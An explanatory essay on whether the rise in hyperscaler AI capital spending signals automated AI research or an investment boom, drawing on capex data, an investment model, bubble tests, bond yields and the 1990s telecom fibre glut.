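# Is AI Computing Spending Driven by Automated Research or by an Investment Boom?

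## What could make spending on AI computing surge?

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings full of servers with their own power and cooling equipment. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, or capex. Five American companies account for most AI capex: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. People in the industry call the companies with the largest data-centre fleets hyperscalers, though some counts leave out Meta or Oracle. Together the five spent about $150 billion in 2023 and plan to spend roughly $800 billion in 2026.

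Spending on AI computing could surge for several reasons. AI systems may already do part of the work of AI research, so a given amount of computing produces faster progress than it used to, and companies have good reason to buy a lot of it. Customers may also be paying for AI products, investors may be betting on future profits, suppliers may be funding their own customers, or companies may be afraid to stop spending while their rivals continue. Only the first explanation would make the spending a sign that AI progress is about to speed up, so an observer who mistakes one of the others for it would raise a false alarm.

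### The spending, year by year

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, took the five firms' capex for 2022 to 2025 from company filings and made their own estimate for 2027. Most of the firms have raised their guidance for 2026 since that paper came out in June. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists what four of them were telling investors at the end of October, and Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours* has Oracle's forecast. In billions of dollars:

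| Firm | 2022 (filed) | 2023 (filed) | 2024 (filed) | 2025 (filed) | 2026 (guided) | 2027 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 70, plus 20–25 in prepayments | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | about 800 before prepayments | 1,090 |

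The total hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. It then rose 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and on current guidance it will slightly more than double in 2026. Wachter and Wachter put it at 0.6% of US output in 2022 and 2.4% in 2026 (on their lower June figure), compared with a peak of about 1.5% for the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

The 2026 column shows planned spending, most of which has already happened. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest firms had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, including $210 billion in the third quarter. They will reach their combined guidance of $720–740 billion if the last quarter roughly matches the third. Companies do revise these plans. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

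For 2027 no firm has given a number. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects a significant increase, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. Meta (2026) is still working out its budget but plans to keep "investing aggressively". Outsiders have filled the gap with estimates that cover different groups of companies:

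- Wachter and Wachter reach $1.09 trillion for the five firms, working from signed contracts, lease commitments and revenue targets.
- Analysts' consensus for the four without Oracle is $1.04 trillion, according to the investment bank Jefferies, whose note 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026) summarises.
- Colette Kress of the chipmaker Nvidia forecast about $1.3 trillion for the five largest hyperscalers, as the German market report *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* recalls. Nvidia sells to all of these companies and gains from high expectations.
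- The bank UBS expects $1.4 trillion of AI capex across all companies, in Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*.
- The research firm TrendForce expects over $1.5 trillion for nine companies, four of them Chinese, in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Much of the spread between estimates comes from which companies they include. Some people doubt that the rise will happen at all. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months.

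The filed figures also have problems, one of which is that they cover different periods. Up to 2025, Wachter and Wachter use Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years, which end in June and May respectively. But Microsoft's $170 billion covers calendar 2026, as Chittum (2026) makes clear in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Microsoft's 2026 column therefore ends eighteen months after its 2025 column, which exaggerates the jump. Oracle's guidance runs to May 2027.

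Leases also make capex figures harder to compare. In Wachter and Wachter's series, Meta's figure includes repayments on finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases), while the figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle are plain cash spending. Microsoft reported capex of $45.2 billion for July to September 2026, but *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* gives $39.4 billion, and the difference is most likely leases. The gap is larger at Oracle, which reported $28.5 billion for its quarter, of which only about $18 billion was net cash outlay, according to Sophia in *Oracle's quarterly revenue beats estimates as AI boom drives cloud demand*.

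The totals also include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and omit some companies closely involved in AI. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) puts 2026 capex at about $86 billion for SpaceX, $38 billion for CoreWeave and $27 billion for Nebius. CoreWeave and Nebius are "neoclouds", young companies that rent out AI chips. Adding their capex to the hyperscalers' total does not count the same money twice, because a hyperscaler that rents from a neocloud books the rent as an operating expense. These problems with the totals are far too small to explain the fivefold rise since 2022, but they make small differences between published totals meaningless.

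### Who uses the computing, and for what

Chip designers such as Nvidia sell to the companies that own data centres, and those companies rent capacity to others. The heaviest renters include AI laboratories, which develop frontier AI models. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic own no large data centres and buy most of their computing from cloud companies. Google and Meta run their laboratories in-house. The laboratories earn money by selling subscriptions and by charging other businesses for each million tokens (roughly, words) that a model produces.

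A laboratory uses its computing for training, experiments, serving customers and research inference. Training creates a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well, and the final run for a released model can occupy a whole data centre for weeks or months. Before committing to a run of that size, researchers test their ideas in many smaller ones, called experiments. Running a finished model is called inference, and laboratories serve customers this way by using the model to answer their requests. Research inference is running a model for the laboratory's own researchers, to write the code for an experiment or analyse the results.

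AI systems doing AI research would show up most directly in spending on research inference, but this is very hard to measure from outside because the same chip can serve customers and run experiments. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the hyperscalers do not separate AI from ordinary cloud services in their accounts. Cloud revenue does not help much either. When Anthropic rents a chip from Amazon, Amazon books a sale whether the chip drafts a customer's contract or tests a new training method. The laboratories' own research budgets, where they are known, come closest to showing the split between research and customer use.

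### Research automation, takeoff and self-sustaining acceleration

Research automation means AI systems doing AI research that people would otherwise do. It is realised when it is already happening and expected when people only forecast it. Both kinds can raise spending on AI computing, and expected automation can do so even if the forecast is wrong.

A takeoff is a period in which AI's contribution to AI research makes AI progress accelerate. Automating research doesn't necessarily cause one. Suppose AI tools let a laboratory finish in nine months what used to take twelve. If new improvements meanwhile become a third harder to find, progress continues at its old pace. If they don't become that much harder to find, progress gets faster, but it keeps accelerating only if the tools keep improving.

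Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition. It requires each round of improvement in AI systems to make the next round come faster, without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing. A surge in capex cannot establish this, because the definition holds computing fixed. At most, rising capex could point to a takeoff that companies are sustaining by adding more chips.

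### Five causes

Each of the following could raise spending on chips and data centres:

- Realised research automation: AI systems already do research work, so an extra chip buys more progress than it used to, and laboratories want more chips for experiments and research inference.
- Paying customers for AI products: people and businesses pay to use AI, and the sellers need computing to serve them.
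- Speculation on future returns: companies build, and investors fund them, for profits that they forecast but do not yet earn. The forecast may concern future customers or research automation that is still only expected.
- Financing loops: a supplier puts money into a customer, who spends it on the supplier's goods and so buys more than its own income would allow.
- Competitive signalling: a company builds to convince rivals, customers and shareholders that it will stay in the race.

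The companies mostly attribute their spending to customer demand. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's finance chief Amy Hood told analysts in October, and Oracle (2026) made the same claim about computing for training and inference. Sellers have every reason to say this, but Google's cloud revenue did rise 103% in the third quarter from a year earlier, and revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rose 48%.

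Spending on AI computing could surge because of a takeoff, a bubble, or ordinary demand from paying customers. An insurer that pays an AI company to process its claims helps fill data centres and justify new ones, even though no AI system has done any research. Real demand can therefore be evidence against a bubble without being evidence for a takeoff. Someone who believes in a takeoff needs evidence that would look different if ordinary customers were using the chips, and strong sales would look the same.

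A single order often has several of these causes. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. Wachter and Wachter base part of their 2027 estimate for Amazon on commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI to use seven gigawatts' worth of Amazon's own chips (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Anthropic may use its share to serve customers, to run research or for both. Some of the money it spends on them may have come from Amazon, and Amazon has to build before most of the revenue arrives. Amazon also has an interest in keeping such a customer away from Google and Microsoft. It is probably more useful to ask how much of the spending would remain if a given cause went away than to look for one cause that explains the order.

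Alphabet and Meta also have mixed reasons for spending. Alphabet's cash burn in the third quarter came from cloud capacity and AI research, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. The company also booked a $7.66 billion operating loss on central activities, which it attributed mainly to AI research and development. Research is therefore absorbing a lot of money, but the loss doesn't show how much of the work AI systems do. CNA adds that investors worry both that the industry is overspending and that a company that spends too little will fall behind. Meta says its AI investments already bring in extra advertising revenue, but it expects its newer AI projects to take longer to pay off. It justified a new class of shares partly by the scale of investment it needs to compete.

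Speculation has a bad name that it does not always deserve. An expectation-driven boom is a surge of investment that rests on forecasts of future returns, whether or not the forecasts prove right, and a company can join one after a perfectly sound calculation. Wachter and Wachter's model shows how. A firm has to choose how much capital to build before it knows whether the productivity of AI will jump. Let p be the probability of a jump, g the factor by which productivity would rise, and α the share of output that goes to capital. In the simplest version of the model, without costs of adjustment, the best capital stock is larger than it would be with no jump in prospect by a factor of

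Ω^(1/(1 − α)), where Ω = (1 − p) + p · g^(1 − α).

In their main calibration, Wachter and Wachter set p at 50% a year for two years and g at about 2.7. If α is one third, a common textbook value, Ω is about 1.47, and the firm should build about 78% more than it would if it expected no jump. Half the time the jump does not come that year, and the firm is left with far more capacity than it can use. The chance of a large gain still justified that risk, so a glut of idle data centres in 2028 would not show that the companies had reasoned badly in 2026. The equations are the same whether the jump comes from research automation, better products or cheaper chips.

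## Can the size of the spending or market optimism reveal the cause?

Managers build data centres and investors buy the companies' shares because they expect to profit. Capital spending and share prices therefore mostly reflect expectations of profit. People may expect AI to be profitable because AI systems have started to do research, because customers are paying, or because everyone else seems confident, and any of these reasons can lead to chip orders of the same size.

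US investment in software and information processing reached 5.35% of output in September 2026, above the previous high of 4.46% from December 2000, according to Jefferies figures reported by NDTV Profit. AI capital spending also accounted for 1.39 percentage points of the economy's 2.1% growth over the preceding year. But national accounts count a new data centre as output when a company builds it, even if no one ever uses it. This contribution to growth is therefore largely the spending itself, and doesn't show that AI makes the economy more productive.

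### Working back from capex to beliefs

Wachter and Wachter try to infer from the spending what managers must believe. In their model, a company keeps adding equipment until the last dollar of it earns just enough to cover its yearly cost. This cost consists of the return that investors require, r, and the share of its value that the equipment loses each year, δ. The best capital stock is then

K = z · (αΩ / (r + δ))^(1/(1 − α)).

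Here z is the current productivity of the AI business and α is the share of output that goes to capital. As before, Ω = (1 − p) + p · g^(1 − α) accounts for the chance p that productivity will jump by a factor g. (In the paper's notation, g is e^ξ, so ξ is the natural logarithm of g.) Capital is proportional to z, so a company whose productivity has doubled wants twice as much equipment.

Wachter and Wachter treat the surge as a response to a jump that had already happened by 2024. They estimate its size as follows:

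- The five largest spenders invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, and equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, they owned $620 billion of it.
- From 2024 to 2027 the five will invest $2,452 billion, on the filed figures, the guidance of June 2026 and the estimate for 2027.
- If productivity rose by a factor g, the companies first had to expand their capital from $620 billion to g times that amount. They then had to replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years.
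- The total comes to $2,452 billion if g is about 2.7.

The latest guidance changes the result only slightly. Using $800 billion for 2026 instead of the June figure of $755 billion raises g from 2.69 to 2.73. But g is the productivity jump that would make the spending worthwhile, and nobody has observed such a jump. Wachter and Wachter say that the boom is in the investment data and not yet in the productivity data.

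For the following years they suppose that another jump of the same size could arrive in 2029, and again in 2030, with a 50% chance each time. This gives a wide range of outcomes:

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | AI's addition to US output by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Very little of this range comes from the capex figures. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it expresses maximum uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and they chose the dates partly because forecasts of advanced AI exist for that period. Capex alone doesn't imply that AI will add 58% to output, since that figure also depends on assuming two more jumps.

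### The same spending from different causes

The estimate of 2.7 depends on Wachter and Wachter's assumption that before 2028 the companies saw almost no chance of a further jump, which they call "admittedly unrealistic". If the companies were partly building ahead of expected gains, the jump that has already happened would be smaller. How much smaller depends on those expectations, which are what an observer is trying to infer from the capex.

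Two companies, both with α equal to one third, could want 2.7 times as much capital as before for different reasons. At the first, which might be a laboratory whose AI systems already do much of its research, AI has already become 2.7 times as productive and managers expect no further change. At the second, AI productivity hasn't changed, but managers see a 50% chance that it will rise to 4.9 times its current level next year. For the second company, Ω is about 1.94, and raising that to the power 1.5 gives the same 2.7-fold increase in desired capital.

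Many other pairs of p and g have the same effect:

| Chance of a jump next year | Jump that justifies 2.7 times the capital |
|---|---|
| It has already happened | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 4.9 times |
| 25% | 10 times |
| 10% | 33 times |

So a manager who sees a 10% chance of a 33-fold gain should order as many chips as one whose chips have already become 2.7 times as productive. This ignores the manager's dislike of risk, which would matter a lot at those odds. Even if every company calculates perfectly, we therefore can't tell from capital spending data whether research automation has already happened or is only expected.

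A jump that has already happened doesn't have to involve research either, because z also rises if hospitals and banks start paying for AI products they used to ignore.

Easy money could also explain part of the surge. Wachter and Wachter set the required return at 15% and depreciation at 25%, so equipment has to earn 40% of its cost each year. If enthusiastic investors accepted a return of 5%, the required earnings would fall to 30% and the optimal capital stock would rise by 54%, with no change in productivity. But for easy money alone to make the capital stock 2.7 times as large, investors would have to accept a return of about −4% a year. The model therefore gives some reason to think that people expect AI to be more productive, but it doesn't show that they are right.

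The model cannot test for a bubble, because Wachter and Wachter assume that companies maximise their own value. Given any level of spending, the formula returns the productivity gain that would justify it, even if managers are mistaken about that gain. Wachter and Wachter say that their method identifies the jump in productivity that managers believe has occurred, and they give the fibre-optic buildout of the late 1990s as a case where such beliefs were wrong.

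The results for individual companies are another reason for caution. The same calculation gives a jump of 2.0 times for Amazon, 3.6 times for Microsoft and 6.1 times for Oracle, but it seems unlikely that AI equipment has improved three times as much at Oracle as at Amazon. Oracle spent only $5 billion in 2022, so any serious move into AI data centres would produce a large ratio.

### News and noise

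Economists describe this problem more generally by distinguishing news shocks from noise shocks. A news shock is information about future productivity that turns out to be right, while a noise shock is a signal that looks just as convincing when it arrives but turns out to be wrong. Paul Beaudry and Franck Portier made the idea of news shocks prominent in 2006, when they found that some movements in US share prices came well before the productivity gains they seemed to reflect.

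Suppose an impressive new model's performance points to a 100% gain in a company's productivity, but half of the variation in such signals has historically been error. A sensible manager plans for a gain of about 50% and orders chips accordingly. The order is the same size whether the signal is right or wrong, because the manager can't tell which it is at the time. The difference appears later, in whether productivity rises.

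Olivier Blanchard, Jean-Paul L'Huillier and Guido Lorenzoni showed in 2013 that if the people making decisions can't separate news from noise, an economist who sees only the same data can't either. Later data help because they include what happened to productivity. Capex is therefore a poor early warning of a takeoff, since spending responds when the signal arrives, before anyone knows whether it is news or noise.

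### How much a doubling of capex should change someone's mind

Capex can still serve as evidence. If AI systems were doing a lot of research, laboratories would probably want more computing, so one would expect spending to surge. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly such an observation favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

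Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer is 20% confident that realised research automation is the main cause of the spending. If it is, capex has a 90% chance of doubling within a year. If it isn't, the chance is still 60%, because paying customers, speculation, financing loops and rivalry can all push spending up. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If capex does double, the observer's odds go from 1 to 4 to 1.5 to 4, which raises their confidence from 20% to only about 27%.

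Someone who thinks ordinary causes rarely double such large budgets might lower the 0.6 to 0.3, and the observer would then end up at 43%. But on current guidance, capex will have risen about fivefold between 2023 and 2026, and the companies mostly attribute this to customer demand. That explanation doesn't involve automated research, so a very low number seems hard to defend.

With the original numbers, a year in which capex failed to double would be more informative than a year in which it doubled. The probability of such a year is 0.1 under automation and 0.4 otherwise, so seeing one would lower the observer's estimate of the probability of automation from 20% to about 6%. In general, when evidence is expected under either explanation, its absence can change the estimate much more than its presence.

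Each year of growth should also not be counted as separate evidence, because data centres take years to build and the contracts a company signs in one year commit it to spending in the next. Much of the 2027 capex will follow from decisions already reflected in the 2026 figures. Three doublings would raise the 20% to about 46% if they were independent, so treating them that way would overstate the evidence.

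Better evidence would be something that rarely happens without automation, even if it is far from certain with automation. For example, an observation with a probability of 0.5 under automation and 0.05 otherwise would raise the observer's probability of automation from 20% to 71%.

### Share prices and bubble tests

Share prices have the same weakness as capex, and some others of their own. A high price can be reasonable even if the profits never come. If a company's profits are certain to grow by 5% a year for twenty years, they will end up 2.7 times as large. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0% or 10% a year throughout, average growth is still 5%, but profits will end up either unchanged or 6.7 times as large, for an average of 3.9 times. The uncertainty raises expected profit by almost half. Investors who don't mind risk should therefore pay more for the uncertain company, even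 though there is a 50% chance that its price will collapse.

Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi built a model in 2009 in which prices rise and fall during a technological revolution without anyone behaving irrationally. As *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes it, the technology at first affects only a few companies, and investors can spread the risk by owning many other things. As the technology spreads, its risks become risks to the whole economy. Investors then demand a higher return for bearing them, which lowers prices, so in this model the technology's success can cause a crash.

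Statistical bubble tests avoid the question of what a share is worth and look at the path of its price. The price of an ordinary share moves roughly like a random walk, in which the latest price is about the best guess for the next one. In a bubble, people pay a high price because they expect a still higher one, so the price has to grow faster as it gets higher. The tests estimate

change in price = a + b · (last price) + error,

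usually with some terms for recent changes. If b is zero, the price is a random walk. If b is clearly positive, the price is "explosive", and the test flags a bubble.

Profits can also grow explosively for a while. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated stock markets without bubbles, in which a new technology raises dividend growth for some years and then matures. A widely used bubble test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of the simulations, but it did so in 93% when applied to prices and in 100% when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

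Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of technology from the real Nasdaq index. They used data from 2006 to 2019 to estimate how the index moves with productivity, patents and investment in information technology, and tested the unexplained part of the index for explosive growth. They found none for 2020 to 2025. The same method found explosive growth during the dot-com boom, from December 1999 to March 2000, although that result depends on the years used for the estimate. After a similar adjustment for seven large technology companies, only Tesla and Apple looked explosive, and Apple had not looked explosive before the adjustment.

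This adjustment is poorly suited to finding what drives capex because it counts IT investment as a sound reason for high prices. In the fitted relationship, 1% more IT investment goes with a Nasdaq about 2.1% higher. If companies overbuild data centres during a bubble, the index's estimated fair value also rises, which makes the bubble harder to detect. On this measure, the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below its fair value between 2020 and 2025, which is doubtful.

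Chen and colleagues discuss this feedback and treat their result only as a limit on how explosive the remainder can be. They also get the same answer when they leave out IT investment, and the unadjusted test shows no explosive episode in the index for those years. So it seems fairly safe to say that the Nasdaq as a whole did not rise explosively up to the end of 2025. The evidence that technology justified the index's level is much weaker.

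The results differ for individual companies. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) designed a bubble test that allows for the large swings in the volatility of AI shares and applied it to twelve companies. For 2022 to 2026, it flags six of them, where chance alone would produce about one. An older test flags eleven, which they consider implausible. When their data ended in early 2026, episodes were still under way at Alphabet, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron. Like Chen and colleagues, they found no sign of a bubble in the Nasdaq index.

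A bubble identified by the test may not be what most people mean by the word. Sarkar and Wells date the end of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, yet Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024. The test had detected a change in how the price was growing. Chen and colleagues find no explosive behaviour for Alphabet once they allow for its revenue and research spending, but they assume that this spending is well founded.

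Wang and Chen point out that anyone who tests whether a price is too high must also assume something about the right price, so a failed test may only mean that the assumption was wrong. Even a perfect test would not show whether a takeoff is happening, because ordinary demand could explain high prices without a bubble, and AI systems might be doing research during a bubble.

### What interest rates should do if people expect a takeoff

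Share prices depend on which companies win and how much profit they keep. A government bond pays the same whoever wins, so interest rates might give a cleaner reading of whether investors expect a takeoff. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this idea from a standard piece of economics. People who expect to be much richer in the future want to spend some of that wealth now. They borrow more and save less, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise until enough people are willing to lend. In its simplest form the relationship is

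r = ρ + θ · (expected growth),

where r is now the real interest rate on safe bonds, ρ measures impatience and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its appeal as people get richer. If θ is 1, expecting growth of 10% a year instead of 2% should add eight percentage points to the real interest rate. Expecting AI to kill everyone should also raise rates, since there is little point in saving for a year that one will probably not live to see.

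In the forum post that came before the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating it. Neither fits the idea that investors in general expect a takeoff soon. If that is right, people who buy AI shares probably expect something less dramatic, or are only a small part of the market.

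But interest rates have not moved as this argument suggests. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 major model releases by four laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds, including inflation-protected bonds, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) contrasts this finding with the theory that interest rates rise if people expect either abundance or extinction.

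Perhaps investors learn from each release that AI will add less to growth than they had hoped. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt this interpretation. Wachter and Wachter offer two reasons why faster growth might leave yields almost unchanged, or even lower them:

- AI makes the future more uncertain as well as richer, and people save more when they are uncertain. With moderate risk aversion, the real rate in their model rises from 3.63% to only 3.81% if no further jumps arrive by 2030, and to 4.16% if AI comes to dominate the economy. With high risk aversion it rises from 3.10% to 3.18% even when AI dominates.
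- Faster growth makes government debt easier to repay. Investors then demand less compensation for the risk of default, which could take 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points off US yields.

These effects could cancel each other out completely. But Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that each household's share of future AI labour will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives, and finds that interest rates rise substantially before any breakthrough. So depending on the model, expecting transformative AI could raise rates a lot or hardly at all.

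Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the word "growth" is also too simple for this purpose. The basic argument works best if people will have more of the things they already buy. If growth mostly brings new things, such as cures that no one can buy today at any price, people might prefer to save for them. It is also doubtful that many people who fear a catastrophe would borrow money to spend.

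I think low rates are still some evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth soon, because the more growth they expected, the harder it would be for small offsetting effects to keep rates low. Low rates are much weaker evidence about whether AI already does part of the research inside a laboratory. Bond investors could easily fail to notice that, or notice it and conclude that it won't change the economy much.

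### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 14% in the month to 23 October 2026, and shares in the AI cloud company CoreWeave fell more than 38%, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. Shares in Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also fell. The Business Times found no single piece of bad news that explained the falls and suggests that investors had started to question whether AI revenue can ever catch up with the spending.

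Managers did not seem to share these doubts. NDTV Profit reports that all four of those companies had raised their capex in the third quarter, and that analysts still expected their combined capex to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, even as lenders became more cautious. Share prices and capex are both supposed to measure optimism about AI, but for a while that autumn share prices fell while capex rose, so the two measures supported opposite conclusions about the likelihood of a takeoff.

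A modest loss of confidence can produce a fall of this size. If investors require a return of 15% a year and come to expect all of a company's future profits one year later than planned, its value drops by 13%, which is close to the fall in the chip index. Investors could have made this adjustment while still believing that AI will transform the economy. They could also have cut their profit forecasts, or demanded a higher return because so much of the stock market now depends on AI.

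The fall therefore doesn't establish that AI shares had been in a bubble, since prices in the Pástor and Veronesi model fall without one. It is also weak evidence against research automation. A laboratory's AI systems could have been taking over more of its research during those weeks while outside shareholders were unaware, or worried that competition would pass the gains on to customers. A fall like this seems about as likely with automation as without it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and an observer's view on automation should hardly change.

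Government bond prices rose during the same month, so their yields fell, even though inflation was rising. If Chow and colleagues are right, lower long-term real yields would suggest that investors expected less growth from AI. Andrews and Farboodi, however, found that lower yields accompany good news about AI progress. The most ordinary explanation is that nervous investors sold shares and bought government bonds for safety.

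## Why did the telecom fibre boom look like real demand?

The fibre-optic build-out of the late 1990s, which Wachter and Wachter cite as a case of mistaken beliefs, is the usual comparison for today's spending on AI computing. American telecom companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre, glass strands that carry data as light, because they expected internet traffic to fill them. Traffic roughly doubled every year, but the companies were building for growth of more than tenfold a year, and by 2002 most of the long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy. In 1999 there was plenty of evidence that demand for the internet was real, but someone who checked it could still have been badly wrong about how much fibre was needed.

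### A growth rate that held for two years

The claim that network traffic doubled every 100 days came from UUNet, a WorldCom subsidiary that ran one of the largest internet backbones (the long-distance links between cities). Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, traces its first formal mention to a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted it as an estimate by UUNet's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce repeated the figure as fact in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, and the Associated Press reported it as news from the government. Investors could then find it in official reports, analysts' notes and newspapers. But Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source behind the reports from the Commerce Department and the telecom regulator, so the repetition added very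 little evidence.

Odlyzko's *Internet growth* notes that in late 2000 James Crowe, head of the fibre builder Level 3, was still telling analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. Crowe concluded that US fibre couldn't possibly meet demand within the next few years. Around the same time, UUNet's chief operating officer told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for the past five years.

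Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T Labs, compared the claim with the traffic statistics they could find. Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.5-fold a year. The middle column below gives their estimates of traffic on US backbones, in terabytes a month, from *Growth of the Internet* (2001). The last column shows what traffic would have been if it had grown at the claimed rate from 1996.

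| December | Estimated traffic | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The claim was about right for 1995 and 1996, when traffic rose roughly ninetyfold as web browsers and flat monthly fees brought the public online. It was badly wrong after that, and by the end of 2000 it overstated traffic by a factor of more than 1,000. Estimates for the later years are rough because few carriers published their traffic. The Australian carrier Telstra did, and its internet traffic almost exactly doubled each year from 1997 to 2000. Coffman and Odlyzko conclude that the crash came because investors noticed that the growth they were counting on wasn't happening, not because traffic suddenly slowed.

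Part of the confusion came from mistaking growth in network capacity for growth in traffic. Odlyzko (2010) points out in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, that UUNet's O'Dell told a conference in May 2000 that the capacity of the company's network doubled every four months. At the end of that year, O'Dell wrote that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold. In a reply on the same list, Odlyzko (2010) says UUNet's executives were mostly talking about their own network, while the press and the public thought they meant the whole internet. At a 1998 conference, the engineer Bob Lucky asked UUNet's John Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, but apparently neither noticed.

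UUNet shared the blame with careless listeners. People familiar with the company told Dreazen that it routinely counted capacity as traffic. Using capacity to measure demand is circular, because every link a carrier builds then counts as evidence that it needs to build more.

Many engineers knew that the claim about traffic growth was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a mailing list what they had believed during the boom, and *summary on Internet traffic growth History* (Young, 2010) reproduces his summary of their answers. Those who had worked on large networks were sure by the late 1990s that traffic was only a little more than doubling each year, but they didn't say so in public. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in a small profession. The backbone company Genuity worried that people would think it was losing market share.

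The claim was also useful in budget fights. AT&T's internet unit was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. The unit's own traffic grew about fourfold, so AT&T appeared to be losing market share, when its share was actually doubling each year. When Odlyzko explained this to the unit at the end of 2000, many managers and engineers seemed disappointed, partly because losing market share had been a good argument for more money.

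### Supply grew much faster than traffic

A carrier sends data down a fibre by rapidly varying a beam of laser light. In wavelength-division multiplexing, lasers of slightly different colours share one fibre, and equipment at the far end separates the colours. Each colour is a channel that carries its own data. A carrier can therefore multiply the capacity of a buried fibre by changing the equipment attached to it, without digging.

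Around 1990 carriers and equipment makers thought they wouldn't need this technology at all, according to Coffman and Odlyzko, and in 1995 the common view was that eight channels per fibre would be enough for a long time. Alderson's *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* puts the state of the art at four to eight channels in 1995 and 128 in 2000, a 16- to 32-fold increase. Carriers were also moving from 2.5 to 10 gigabits per second per channel. Together these changes let the best equipment send 64 to 128 times as much data through one fibre.

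Carriers expanded the US long-distance fibre network about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. If each fibre could carry 100 times as much data as before, potential capacity rose about 500-fold, while demand on the network rose only about fourfold. This would have been a lot of fibre even if internet traffic had grown at the advertised rate for the first year or two.

Demand rose so little partly because long-distance networks also carried telephone calls and companies' private data lines, which grew more slowly. At the end of 2000, voice still accounted for more traffic than the internet. If internet traffic doubled in a year while voice grew 10%, total traffic would rise by only about 40%. Carriers that applied the internet's growth rate to their whole network would have overestimated demand even if that rate was correct.

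Many people believed that new capacity would fill up immediately. In 1998 Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, wrote that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". Coffman and Odlyzko checked this idea against data from JANET, Britain's academic network, which doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in May 1998. In a press release, JANET reported brisk use of the new capacity and took it as a sign of suppressed demand. But daily records show that traffic rose by less than a third, and average weekday use fell from nearly 60% of capacity to about a third.

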